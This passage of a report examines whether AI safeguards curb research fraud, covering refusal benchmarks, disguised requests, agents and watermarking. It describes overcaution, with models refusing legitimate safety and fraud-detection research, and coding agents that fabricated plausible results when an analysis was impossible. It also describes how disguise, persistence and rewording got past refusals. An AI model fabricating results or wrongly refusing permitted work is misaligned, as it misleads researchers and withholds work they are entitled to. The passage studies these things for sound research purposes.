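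Invented data present a similar problem. Momosaki and colleagues had an honest reason to generate artificial hip-fracture patients, but a forger could ask for the same file. The data become fraudulent only when someone presents them as real, which happens after the conversation with the model has ended.

Models also sometimes refuse legitimate research requests. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 refused some reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, though less often than other recent Claude models. In one case, a researcher wanted to make test questions more realistic so that a model could not tell it was being tested, and Claude treated this as an attempt to deceive. A model could similarly mistake research on fraud for fraud, because people who test detectors have to make fakes.

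### Thirteen models and five kinds of request

Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv, and Alexander Alemi, an Anthropic researcher acting in a personal capacity, tested how easily people could get chatbots to help them produce papers for arXiv. They posted their results in January 2026. Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes the test, which covered 13 models and five classes of request. These ranged in malice from requests by curious amateurs with their own theories of physics to deliberate attempts at fraud. A language model rated how much each answer helped.

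When asked only once, GPT-5 refused or redirected every request. In longer exchanges, where the simulated user kept the conversation going with simple replies, every model eventually helped with at least some requests. Claude models were the most resistant, and early GPT models and xAI's Grok models were the least. In one case, Grok-4 wrote a machine-learning paper with invented results and labelled it as fictional, but a user could easily delete that label.

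All 13 models gave some help, but not all of them necessarily invented data. "Help" included information that a user could act on as well as finished text, and some of the requests involved no fraud. Alemi's website argues that amateurs with pet theories should go somewhere other than arXiv, so a model might count as unhelpful to science merely for encouraging them to post there.

The ranking also needs independent support, because an Anthropic employee helped start the project and Claude Code, the company's coding agent, did most of the design and testing. Matt Spick, who worked on the studies of formulaic papers, still considers the findings "a wake-up call to developers".

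### Anthropic's stricter measure

Anthropic ran a similar test on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. An AI system played the user at five levels, again ranging from a curious non-scientist to someone planning deliberate fraud. It tried to get help without contributing new ideas or doing any of the work. Anthropic counted how often the tested model wrote content that someone could use fraudulently.

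Claude Opus 4.6 did so for one of 90 prompts, or about 1 per cent. The rate for Grok-3 was over 30 per cent, according to Scientific American. These rates are not comparable with the results of Alemi and Ginsparg's test, which also counted useful advice.

There were only 90 prompts, so the true rate for Claude could plausibly be as high as 6 per cent. It could also be higher for users who openly want to commit fraud. If Anthropic divided the prompts evenly among the five levels, only 18 involved deliberate fraud, and one failure among those 18 would be almost 6 per cent.

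Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, so it may have favoured its successor. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had models score the same records of an AI agent's work, sometimes telling them that Claude had produced the records and sometimes naming a competitor. Opus 4.5 raised its scores by less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale when told the work was Claude's. Favouritism of that size is unlikely to explain the gap between 1 and 30 per cent.

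### SciIntBench: the same request with more or less disguise

In *SciIntBench*, Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna (2026) tested how much the wording of a request matters. They wrote five requests for each of 270 research scenarios, 1,350 in all. Four are for the same improper help, disguised to different degrees, and the fifth is for honest help in the same situation. The scenarios span machine learning, biomedicine and social science, and cover ten areas of research conduct, including fabrication, authorship, peer review and privacy.

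The team sent every request to 16 models from six companies, the newest released in March 2026. GPT-5.5 graded the answers, and three people checked a sample of 1,000. The table shows the average refusal rate and how closely GPT-5.5's grades matched the majority view of the three checkers.

| Version of the request | Refusal rate | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most open | 79.4% | 87.5% | 0.616 |
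| Open | 55.5% | 93.0% | 0.858 |
| Disguised | 45.4% | 77.7% | 0.545 |
| Most disguised | 28.3% | 96.5% | 0.910 |

Kappa (κ) measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of answers on which the graders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Meguimtsop and colleagues report an overall kappa of 0.857, but this combines improper and honest requests. The two kinds had separate sets of labels that graders could not confuse, so the overall figure makes the grading look more reliable than it was.

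GPT-5.5 disagreed with the human majority on more than a fifth of the answers to the moderately disguised requests. The three people also found these answers hard to judge, and all agreed on only 77.2 per cent of them. Agreement was much better for the most disguised requests, so the figure of 28.3 per cent for those is more reliable than the 45.4 per cent for the moderately disguised ones.

Disguise explains only part of the fall in the refusal rate from 79.4 to 28.3 per cent. Many of the most open requests only ask whether an action is acceptable, while the most disguised ones ask for a finished piece of work. A model can easily answer that an action is wrong, and the graders count that as a refusal. It is fairer to compare the second and fourth versions, because both ask the model to do the work. Between those two, the refusal rate fell from 55.5 to 28.3 per cent, about half the full drop.

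Models did not consistently refuse more often when the user's intentions were worse. Among the most open requests, they refused 90.5 per cent of those from users who did not realise that the action was wrong, 71.6 per cent from users knowingly cutting corners and 76.2 per cent from users set on deliberate deception. Models also refused more often when a request involved the treatment of people and animals or the integrity of peer review than when it involved fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

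When models did refuse, they explained the problem and suggested an honest alternative in 66 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the version. Such an answer could help a researcher who had misunderstood the rules, though a determined forger could ignore it.

Most companies' newer models refused more often than their older ones, but disguising the requests still reduced refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.6 held up relatively well, while most of GPT-4o's refusals disappeared as the requests became more disguised. This university test supports the high ranking of Claude models in Alemi and Ginsparg's results. The choice of grader made little difference, as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave almost identical refusal rates for Anthropic's models. No model was both the most resistant to the most disguised requests and the most helpful with honest ones.

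The test does not closely match normal use. Each conversation consisted of a single request, and the team limited most answers to 400 tokens, or roughly 300 English words. Google's Gemini models used much of that allowance on internal reasoning, so the team had them begin by stating whether they would comply, which may have changed what they did. Claude Fable 5 wrote two of the four improper versions by reworking the researchers' originals, and real users may phrase their requests differently.

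### Models call more requests misconduct than they refuse

A model might help with a disguised request because it fails to detect the misconduct. To check this, Meguimtsop and Acuna asked eight models whether fulfilling each SciIntBench request would be misconduct. In separate conversations, they had the same models respond to the requests normally.

The models identified 91 per cent of the most disguised requests as misconduct but still helped with 66 per cent of those they had identified. Among all the improper requests that each model identified, the share it helped with ranged from 5.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 72.5 per cent for GPT-4o. Failure to recognise misconduct therefore explains only a small part of why the models help with it.

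However, the models also labelled about a quarter of the honest requests as misconduct. They refused only 2 per cent of the honest requests, so some of the gap between recognising misconduct and refusing to help may come from models needing stronger grounds to refuse than to raise a concern. Giving them written principles of research conduct before they judged the requests did not make them better at telling honest requests from misconduct.

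The question may also have made the models more likely to judge a request improper. Meguimtsop and Acuna acknowledge that the experiment cannot show whether a model had identified a request as improper when it helped, because the models judged and answered the requests in separate conversations.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which they changed one feature of a request at a time. Claude Fable 5.1 did the rewriting but refused 40 of the 200 requests they gave it, although the purpose was legitimate research. After checks, 116 rewritten requests remained. Asking whether an action was acceptable, instead of telling the model to do it, raised the refusal rate from 52 to 88 per cent. Stating which facts the text would hide or misrepresent raised it from 49 to 65 per cent. A model's refusal therefore depends partly on how candid the user is, which makes it a weak barrier against someone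 who intends to deceive.

### Two instructions that raise refusals

Meguimtsop and Acuna then tested two additions to the system prompt. In one, they told the model to state, before answering, whether a request would assist misconduct or a questionable research practice. In the other, they listed ten principles of responsible research and told the model not to help anyone break them.

| | No added instruction | Assess the request first | Reminder of principles |
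|---|---|---|---|
| Improper requests refused | 58% | 87% | 86% |
| Most disguised requests refused | 33% | 76% | 71% |
| Honest requests refused | 2% | 6% | 4% |

The improvement is large for such a cheap change, but even a small rise in false refusals can affect many people if most users are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 research requests are improper. Telling the model to assess requests first would stop another 29 improper ones (87 − 58), but it would also turn away many more honest users:

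9,900 × (0.06 − 0.02) = 396

That is about 14 extra false refusals for each additional improper request stopped. For the reminder of principles, the figure is about seven.

Nobody knows the real share of improper requests, and this calculation probably overstates the harm from false refusals. The honest requests in SciIntBench are designed to resemble misconduct, so a model would be less likely to refuse everyday questions about statistics or grammar. A researcher whose honest request is refused may also need only a minute to explain what they want.

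The instructions worked much better on some models than on others. Telling models to assess requests before answering raised DeepSeek V3.2's refusal rate for the most disguised requests from 8.5 to 86 per cent, but raised that of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick from 5.6 to only 31.1 per cent. The requests stayed the same, so the experiment does not show how well either instruction would work against users who adapted their requests to get around it.

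### When an agent runs the analysis

An AI agent that analyses data may never receive a clearly improper request. *SciIntegrity-Bench* showed that agents sometimes invent missing data without being asked, and a user's expectations can push them towards a false result.

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested this by asking two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to repeat the analyses in published papers. In one condition, the instructions nudged the agents towards confirming the published results, using requests about methods that sounded reasonable. When an analysis could not be completed, both agents abandoned their correct assessment that it was impossible and fabricated plausible results, using numbers from the published paper to fill the gaps.

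On these impossible tasks, accuracy fell to 70 per cent for Claude Code and 60 per cent for Codex. Across all tasks, however, Claude Code's accuracy barely changed with the nudges, and Codex's rose from 62.1 to 74.1 per cent. An agent's overall score can therefore improve while it becomes less honest about what it cannot do.

Agents also make it easier to p-hack, or try different analyses until one gives a significant result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) warns that an agent can run each extra comparison in seconds. It also cites research by Asher and colleagues in which coding agents refused to p-hack but complied after a change in wording.

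*Inference after coding agents* (2026) argues that an agent's own caution cannot guarantee valid statistics, and proposes checking the agent's behaviour. The method reruns the agent and its analysis on smaller samples of the same data. Researchers can then estimate how much more likely the agent is to choose an analysis when the result looks favourable, and correct the statistics for that tendency. Unlike a refusal, the method works even if nobody recognises the original request as improper.

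### Newer models and image generators

New models do not always improve on earlier ones. In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, except that Mythos has fewer safeguards and is available only to approved users. In tests covering many kinds of harmful request, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It was also more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify.

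The safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chat service improved the results, much as the added instructions did in Meguimtsop and Acuna's experiment. But the newer model's system card, unlike the one for Opus 4.6, has no separate section on junk science, so it does not show whether the newer model is more or less willing to help with research fraud.

The main refusal tests use only written requests and answers, so they do not cover image generators. Detection experiments show that these tools will at least sometimes produce what a forger needs. ChatGPT made the fakes for both Gosselin's test and Luo and colleagues' experiment, but neither study measured how often it refused. Refusal would also be hard to justify in many cases, because a teacher, for example, might want an artificial blot for a lesson.

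### Willingness to help and usefulness to a forger

A refusal rate does not measure how much a forger would gain from the answers a model does give. A model that readily invents a table may produce averages that fail a simple arithmetic check, while another may refuse to write a fake paper but give advice that makes one more convincing. Elisabeth Bik told Scientific American that suggestions from the 13 models could eventually help a user create a fake paper even when the models did not write it.

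For *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built long tasks that imitate the successive steps of a scam or cyberattack, and used them to measure how much practical help a model provides. The tasks do not cover research fraud.

Taloni, Coco and colleagues measured how well datasets invented by a model passed statistical checks, and SciIntBench measured how often models refused to help. Neither measured both. A test that did could show how often a person who asks a model for fake data gets something a journal would accept.

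## Do safeguards on AI models reduce misconduct or move it elsewhere?

No published study appears to have measured whether safeguards on AI models reduce real research misconduct. Researchers have counted how often models refuse test requests, but they have not tracked what people do after a refusal. Indirect evidence suggests that refusals stop some people who would cheat only if it were easy, while more determined people turn to another tool. Moving to another tool, method or journal when one route closes is called displacement, and how much of it occurs probably matters more than how often the strictest model refuses.

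### Blocked countries that used ChatGPT anyway

The closest thing to a real-world test is OpenAI's decision not to offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Users of the early versions needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (*Where there's a will there's a way*, 2024) examined whether this kept scientists in the blocked countries from using ChatGPT. They trained a program on abstracts before and after ChatGPT polished them, then used it to look for ChatGPT's style in preprints from three large collections.

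In roughly the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, when it had no major rival, authors in countries where it was blocked used it about as often as authors elsewhere. Later they used it more. By August 2023, a detection program found ChatGPT use in about 22 per cent of preprints from China, compared with 11 per cent from countries with access.

The blocks might still have reduced use if demand was already much higher in China. To check, the team compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language, since authors there should have similar reasons to want help with English. Use was again no lower in the blocked countries. The comparison is imperfect, because the pressure to publish may differ between China and, for example, South Korea. But people could get around the blocks, as sellers soon offered approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and connections through other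 countries.

The study measured help with writing, most of it presumably honest. Blocking a whole service also differs from refusing a request, because a block gives honest people a strong reason to get around it and little reason to feel guilty. The result mainly shows how quickly a market can form when a company withholds something many researchers want.

### Why misconduct may simply move

Models differ widely in what they refuse, so someone refused by one model can try another. Matt Spick told *Nature*, in an article reprinted by *Scientific American*, that "guard rails are easily circumvented", especially when developers make models agreeable to keep users engaged.

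Open-weight models are even harder to control. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run a private copy. The copy keeps the refusals learned in training, but users can retrain it to remove them. It lacks the provider's system prompt, classifiers and account checks, and the developer cannot recall it.

Meguimtsop and Acuna found that Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused only 4.1 per cent of the most disguised requests. Telling it to assess each request first raised this to 44.8 per cent. This is one of the more promising remedies, but it is weaker for open-weight models because the instruction goes in the system prompt, which users write themselves when they run their own copy.

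Many steps in a fraud are also legitimate requests on their own, and a model that handles one step cannot detect from it how the user will combine the results.

People can produce formulaic papers without asking a model for anything improper. They can request a real analysis of real survey data, and a model could stop them only by refusing to help with ordinary epidemiology.

Paper mills also have an advantage over individuals in getting around safeguards. They already move to new journals when an index drops the old ones, and once a mill finds a model that complies with its requests, it can use that model for hundreds of papers. A doctor who wants a single paper would have to make the same effort to find such a model.

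### Why some people may stop

Some people who ask for improper help have no settled plan to commit fraud. Meguimtsop and colleagues cite earlier research in which people justified misconduct as a practical response to pressure and deadlines. Someone under that pressure might drop the idea after a refusal, particularly if the refusal includes an honest way to meet the deadline.

Experiments on cheating also suggest that many people act dishonestly only when they can keep some distance from the act. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 studies with more than 8,000 people. In some of them, participants reported the result of a die roll and earned more for higher numbers. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, 95 per cent were honest when they reported the result themselves,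 compared with 12 to 16 per cent when they only had to set a machine's goal on a scale from accuracy to profit.

If a model refuses to fabricate measurements and people have to type them in by hand, some may decide not to. A human assistant might also have refused to help. In a die-roll task, people acting on someone else's behalf followed 42 per cent of fully dishonest instructions, while GPT-4 followed 93 per cent.

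These were games with small rewards, however, and a promotion is a much stronger temptation. The participants who cheated most had only set the model a vague goal, which would give it little reason to refuse. Köbis and colleagues also found that guardrails usually reduced the models' compliance without eliminating it. The most effective guardrail was an explicit ban on cheating in the user's own message, which someone who wanted to cheat would be unlikely to add. The studies measured whether the models obeyed but did not track what people did after a refusal.

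The wording of a refusal may affect whether a user tries another model, since someone who finds the answer helpful may have less reason to. Most refusals in SciIntBench came with an explanation and an honest alternative. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that giving general information without usable details reduced users' negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, but models rarely answered this way by default. The study measured opinions of the answers, so it does not show that anyone abandoned a harmful plan.

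Small obstacles may also deter some people. Bao and colleagues mention research on digital piracy suggesting that restrictions can discourage casual users, even if they don't discourage professional ones.

### What happens when other crimes become harder

Criminologists have studied displacement for decades, mostly for measures such as better locks and police patrols. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made crime harder in a particular setting. About 26 per cent of the checks for displacement found signs of it, and when it occurred it usually cancelled out only part of the gain. A similar share found that crime also fell outside the area or group that the project covered.

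These percentages are only a rough guide. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that many of the evaluations were too poorly designed to support a confident judgement. But *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011), a later review of policing, also concluded that displacement was "far from inevitable".

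One reason is that moving takes effort. A burglar who finds a house well protected must choose another, learn about it and accept new risks. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, only 43 per cent said they would look for another opportunity if something prevented a burglary.

The analogy with AI fails here because a second chatbot may be free, takes seconds to open and adds little risk of getting caught. Most of the research is also about crime that moves between places, and criminologists know much less about offenders who switch tools. Displaced research fraud is harder to measure than burglary that moves to the next neighbourhood, because nobody has a reliable count of fabricated papers.

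Online crime is a closer comparison. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) studied a police campaign against websites that sell attacks that flood other sites with traffic. The first wave of closures, in December 2022, cut the worldwide volume of attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for about six weeks at most. A second wave had little effect. Sites that reopened under new addresses attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visitors, so the campaign hurt individual sellers much more than the trade as a whole. However, the sellers' customers had already decided to pay for an attack, whereas some people who ask a chatbot for improper help may be less committed.

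### How persistence changes the result

An example with invented numbers shows how displacement reduces the benefit of a strict model. Suppose 1,000 people each make one improper request to a strict model, which refuses 950 of them. Of those 950 people, 80 per cent (760) try one weaker model, which refuses 30 per cent of them (228). The other 190 give up after the first refusal. The refusals therefore prevent 418 requests from succeeding (190 + 228), not 950. In general:

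requests prevented = N × r₁ × (1 − s + s × r₂)

Here N is the number of requests, r₁ and r₂ are the refusal rates of the strict and weaker models, and s is the share of refused people who try again. If those people keep trying until some model agrees, r₂ no longer matters and the result is N × r₁ × (1 − s), or 190.

The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

| Change | Prevented if people try one more model | Prevented if they try until a model agrees |
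|---|---|---|
| None | 418 | 190 |
| Strict model refuses every request | 440 | 200 |
| Weaker model refuses 60% instead of 30% | 646 | 190 |
| 40% try again instead of 80% | 684 | 570 |

Making the strict model perfect adds very little. Improving the weaker model helps much more, but only if people stop after two attempts. Reducing the share who try again helps whether or not they stop after two. Persistence therefore matters most, but nobody has measured it for research fraud. If people behaved like the burglars, with 43 per cent trying again, the two models would prevent about 664 requests, or 542 if those who tried again never gave up.

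The example assumes that the weaker model refuses 30 per cent of the requests that the strict one has already refused. It would probably refuse more, because many of those requests would be blatant. On the other hand, people can reword a request without changing models. Someone whose requests are all refused can also still commit fraud by inventing the numbers by hand or buying a paper from a mill.

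### The cost of refusals to honest research

Stricter refusals make legitimate work harder for researchers who need simulated patients, lecturers who want a fake blot for a class, and people who test fraud detectors. Meguimtsop and Acuna already lost a fifth of their planned rewrites because Claude Fable 5.1 refused.

Explaining an honest purpose to a model may not always help. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused requests from people who protect computer networks 2.72 times as often when the requests contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit", as when they were neutrally worded. The models refused more often when users said they had authorisation, perhaps because attackers make the same claim. If models treat people who study research fraud the same way, a truthful explanation could make a refusal more likely.

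Safeguards can also burden honest researchers more than forgers, because a forger can use any model, while an honest researcher may have to use the one their university has approved for confidential data.

### Marks on AI-made images and text

Companies can also mark what their models produce so that others can check its origin. A provenance record is a signed note in a file's metadata that states which tool made or edited the file. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself. In May 2026, OpenAI began combining the two for images and released a preview of a public tool that checks for both (*Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026).

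Such marks could help with forged figures. Experts in Luo and colleagues' test could not recognise blots and tumour pictures that ChatGPT had altered, but an editor could check a suspect figure for a mark without judging how realistic it looked. This would mainly catch opportunists who use a popular service and do not think about marks. Format changes and screenshots can remove the metadata. The watermark is more durable, but if OpenAI's tool finds neither mark, the image's origin remains unknown. The tool would also miss images from other companies' generators.

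Since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. On 2 December the duty was extended to systems already on the market before August, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Common technical standards are still unfinished. The law will have less effect on private copies of open-weight models, because the developer cannot ensure that users keep the marking.

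Text is harder to mark than images. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several equally suitable next words and normally picks one using a random number. With a watermark, a secret key and the preceding words determine the choice instead. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can check whether the words fit the pattern the key produces.

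In a simplified version with two equally likely words at each point, unmarked text would match the key half the time. The probability of matching at all of n points by chance is:

0.5ⁿ

The chance of matching the watermark's pattern by coincidence is one in 32 for five word choices but about one in a million for 20, so longer passages give much stronger evidence. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU's voluntary code on marking set a threshold of about 150 words for text. Factual passages contain fewer free choices, and a complete rewrite removes the pattern.

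A text watermark is weak evidence of fraud, because many honest authors use AI for their writing. Light proofreading leaves few traces, but Claude chooses every word of a translation, so an honest study it translated would carry the same kind of mark as one it invented. The mark might also miss invented data if a model writes a program to generate the measurements, because the numbers then come from the program and not from the model's choice of words.

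Text watermarks may be more useful for checking peer reviews. IOP Publishing, for example, does not allow reviewers to generate their reports with AI. But journals may have trouble getting access to detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists independent researchers, educational organisations and law enforcement among those who can apply to use its watermark detector, but does not mention scientific publishers.

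### Monitoring accounts and helping investigators

A model's refusal is based on a single conversation, but an AI company can look for patterns across an entire account. A customer who produces hundreds of near-identical manuscripts for different authors might be running a paper mill. Account monitoring is therefore better suited to catching mills than individual forgers, whose few conversations would resemble ordinary research. It could also detect the mass production of formulaic papers, which refusals cannot prevent.

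Monitoring accounts for large numbers of similar manuscripts could flag honest users, because translation services, editing companies and university statistics departments handle them too. It would also expose unpublished research to the AI company's scrutiny. A paper mill could respond by spreading its work over several accounts or running an open-weight model. The trade in ChatGPT accounts that Bao and colleagues describe suggests that a mill could also replace a closed account.

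AI companies could do more to help once an institution suspects someone. A chat log may show whether a researcher asked for invented results, and the company might still have a copy after the researcher has deleted it. These records could help investigate lone forgers as well as paper mills, provided they had used a company's service. Releasing records only for specific, properly authorised investigations would have little effect on most honest users, but keeping conversations for longer would create a privacy risk for everyone. A text watermark such as Anthropic's could not replace these records, because it contains no information about the user.

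### Checks and incentives that do not depend on the model

Raw-data checks work whichever tool a forger used. A blot generated by ChatGPT or a private copy of an open-weight model has no genuine record on an imaging machine. Wu Di, an editor at a Chinese science journal, said in *AI让论文更好写，学术诚信如何“不掉链子”* (China Youth Daily, 2026) that the journal treats AI-detector results only as a reference. If editors have doubts, they ask for the original data, images and analysis code.

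These checks apply to both paper mills and individuals, but they take time. Honest authors must keep and supply the records, and editors must examine them while submissions are rising. IOP Publishing's submissions have grown by 55 per cent in three years, according to the same article. AI can also invent raw data, so a data file is most useful when editors can compare it with an independent record.

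Authors may respond to journal checks by choosing a journal with looser ones. They can lose credit by doing so, because many employers count only papers in indexed journals, and indexes can drop careless journals. Switching to a less careful chatbot involves no such loss, so displacement may be a smaller problem for journal checks than for model refusals.

Changing what employers reward would address the demand for fraud. In the *Nature* article that Scientific American reprinted, Elisabeth Bik said that when powerful text tools meet intense pressure to publish, "some people will inevitably test the boundaries". In the worked example, 810 of the 1,000 requests succeed if people keep trying until a model agrees. A perfect strict model would reduce that to 800, while halving the number of people who wanted improper help would reduce it to 405. Weaker pressure to publish should also reduce the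 number of formulaic papers and would benefit many honest researchers. AI companies cannot make this change, and the universities that could make it often gain from the extra papers.
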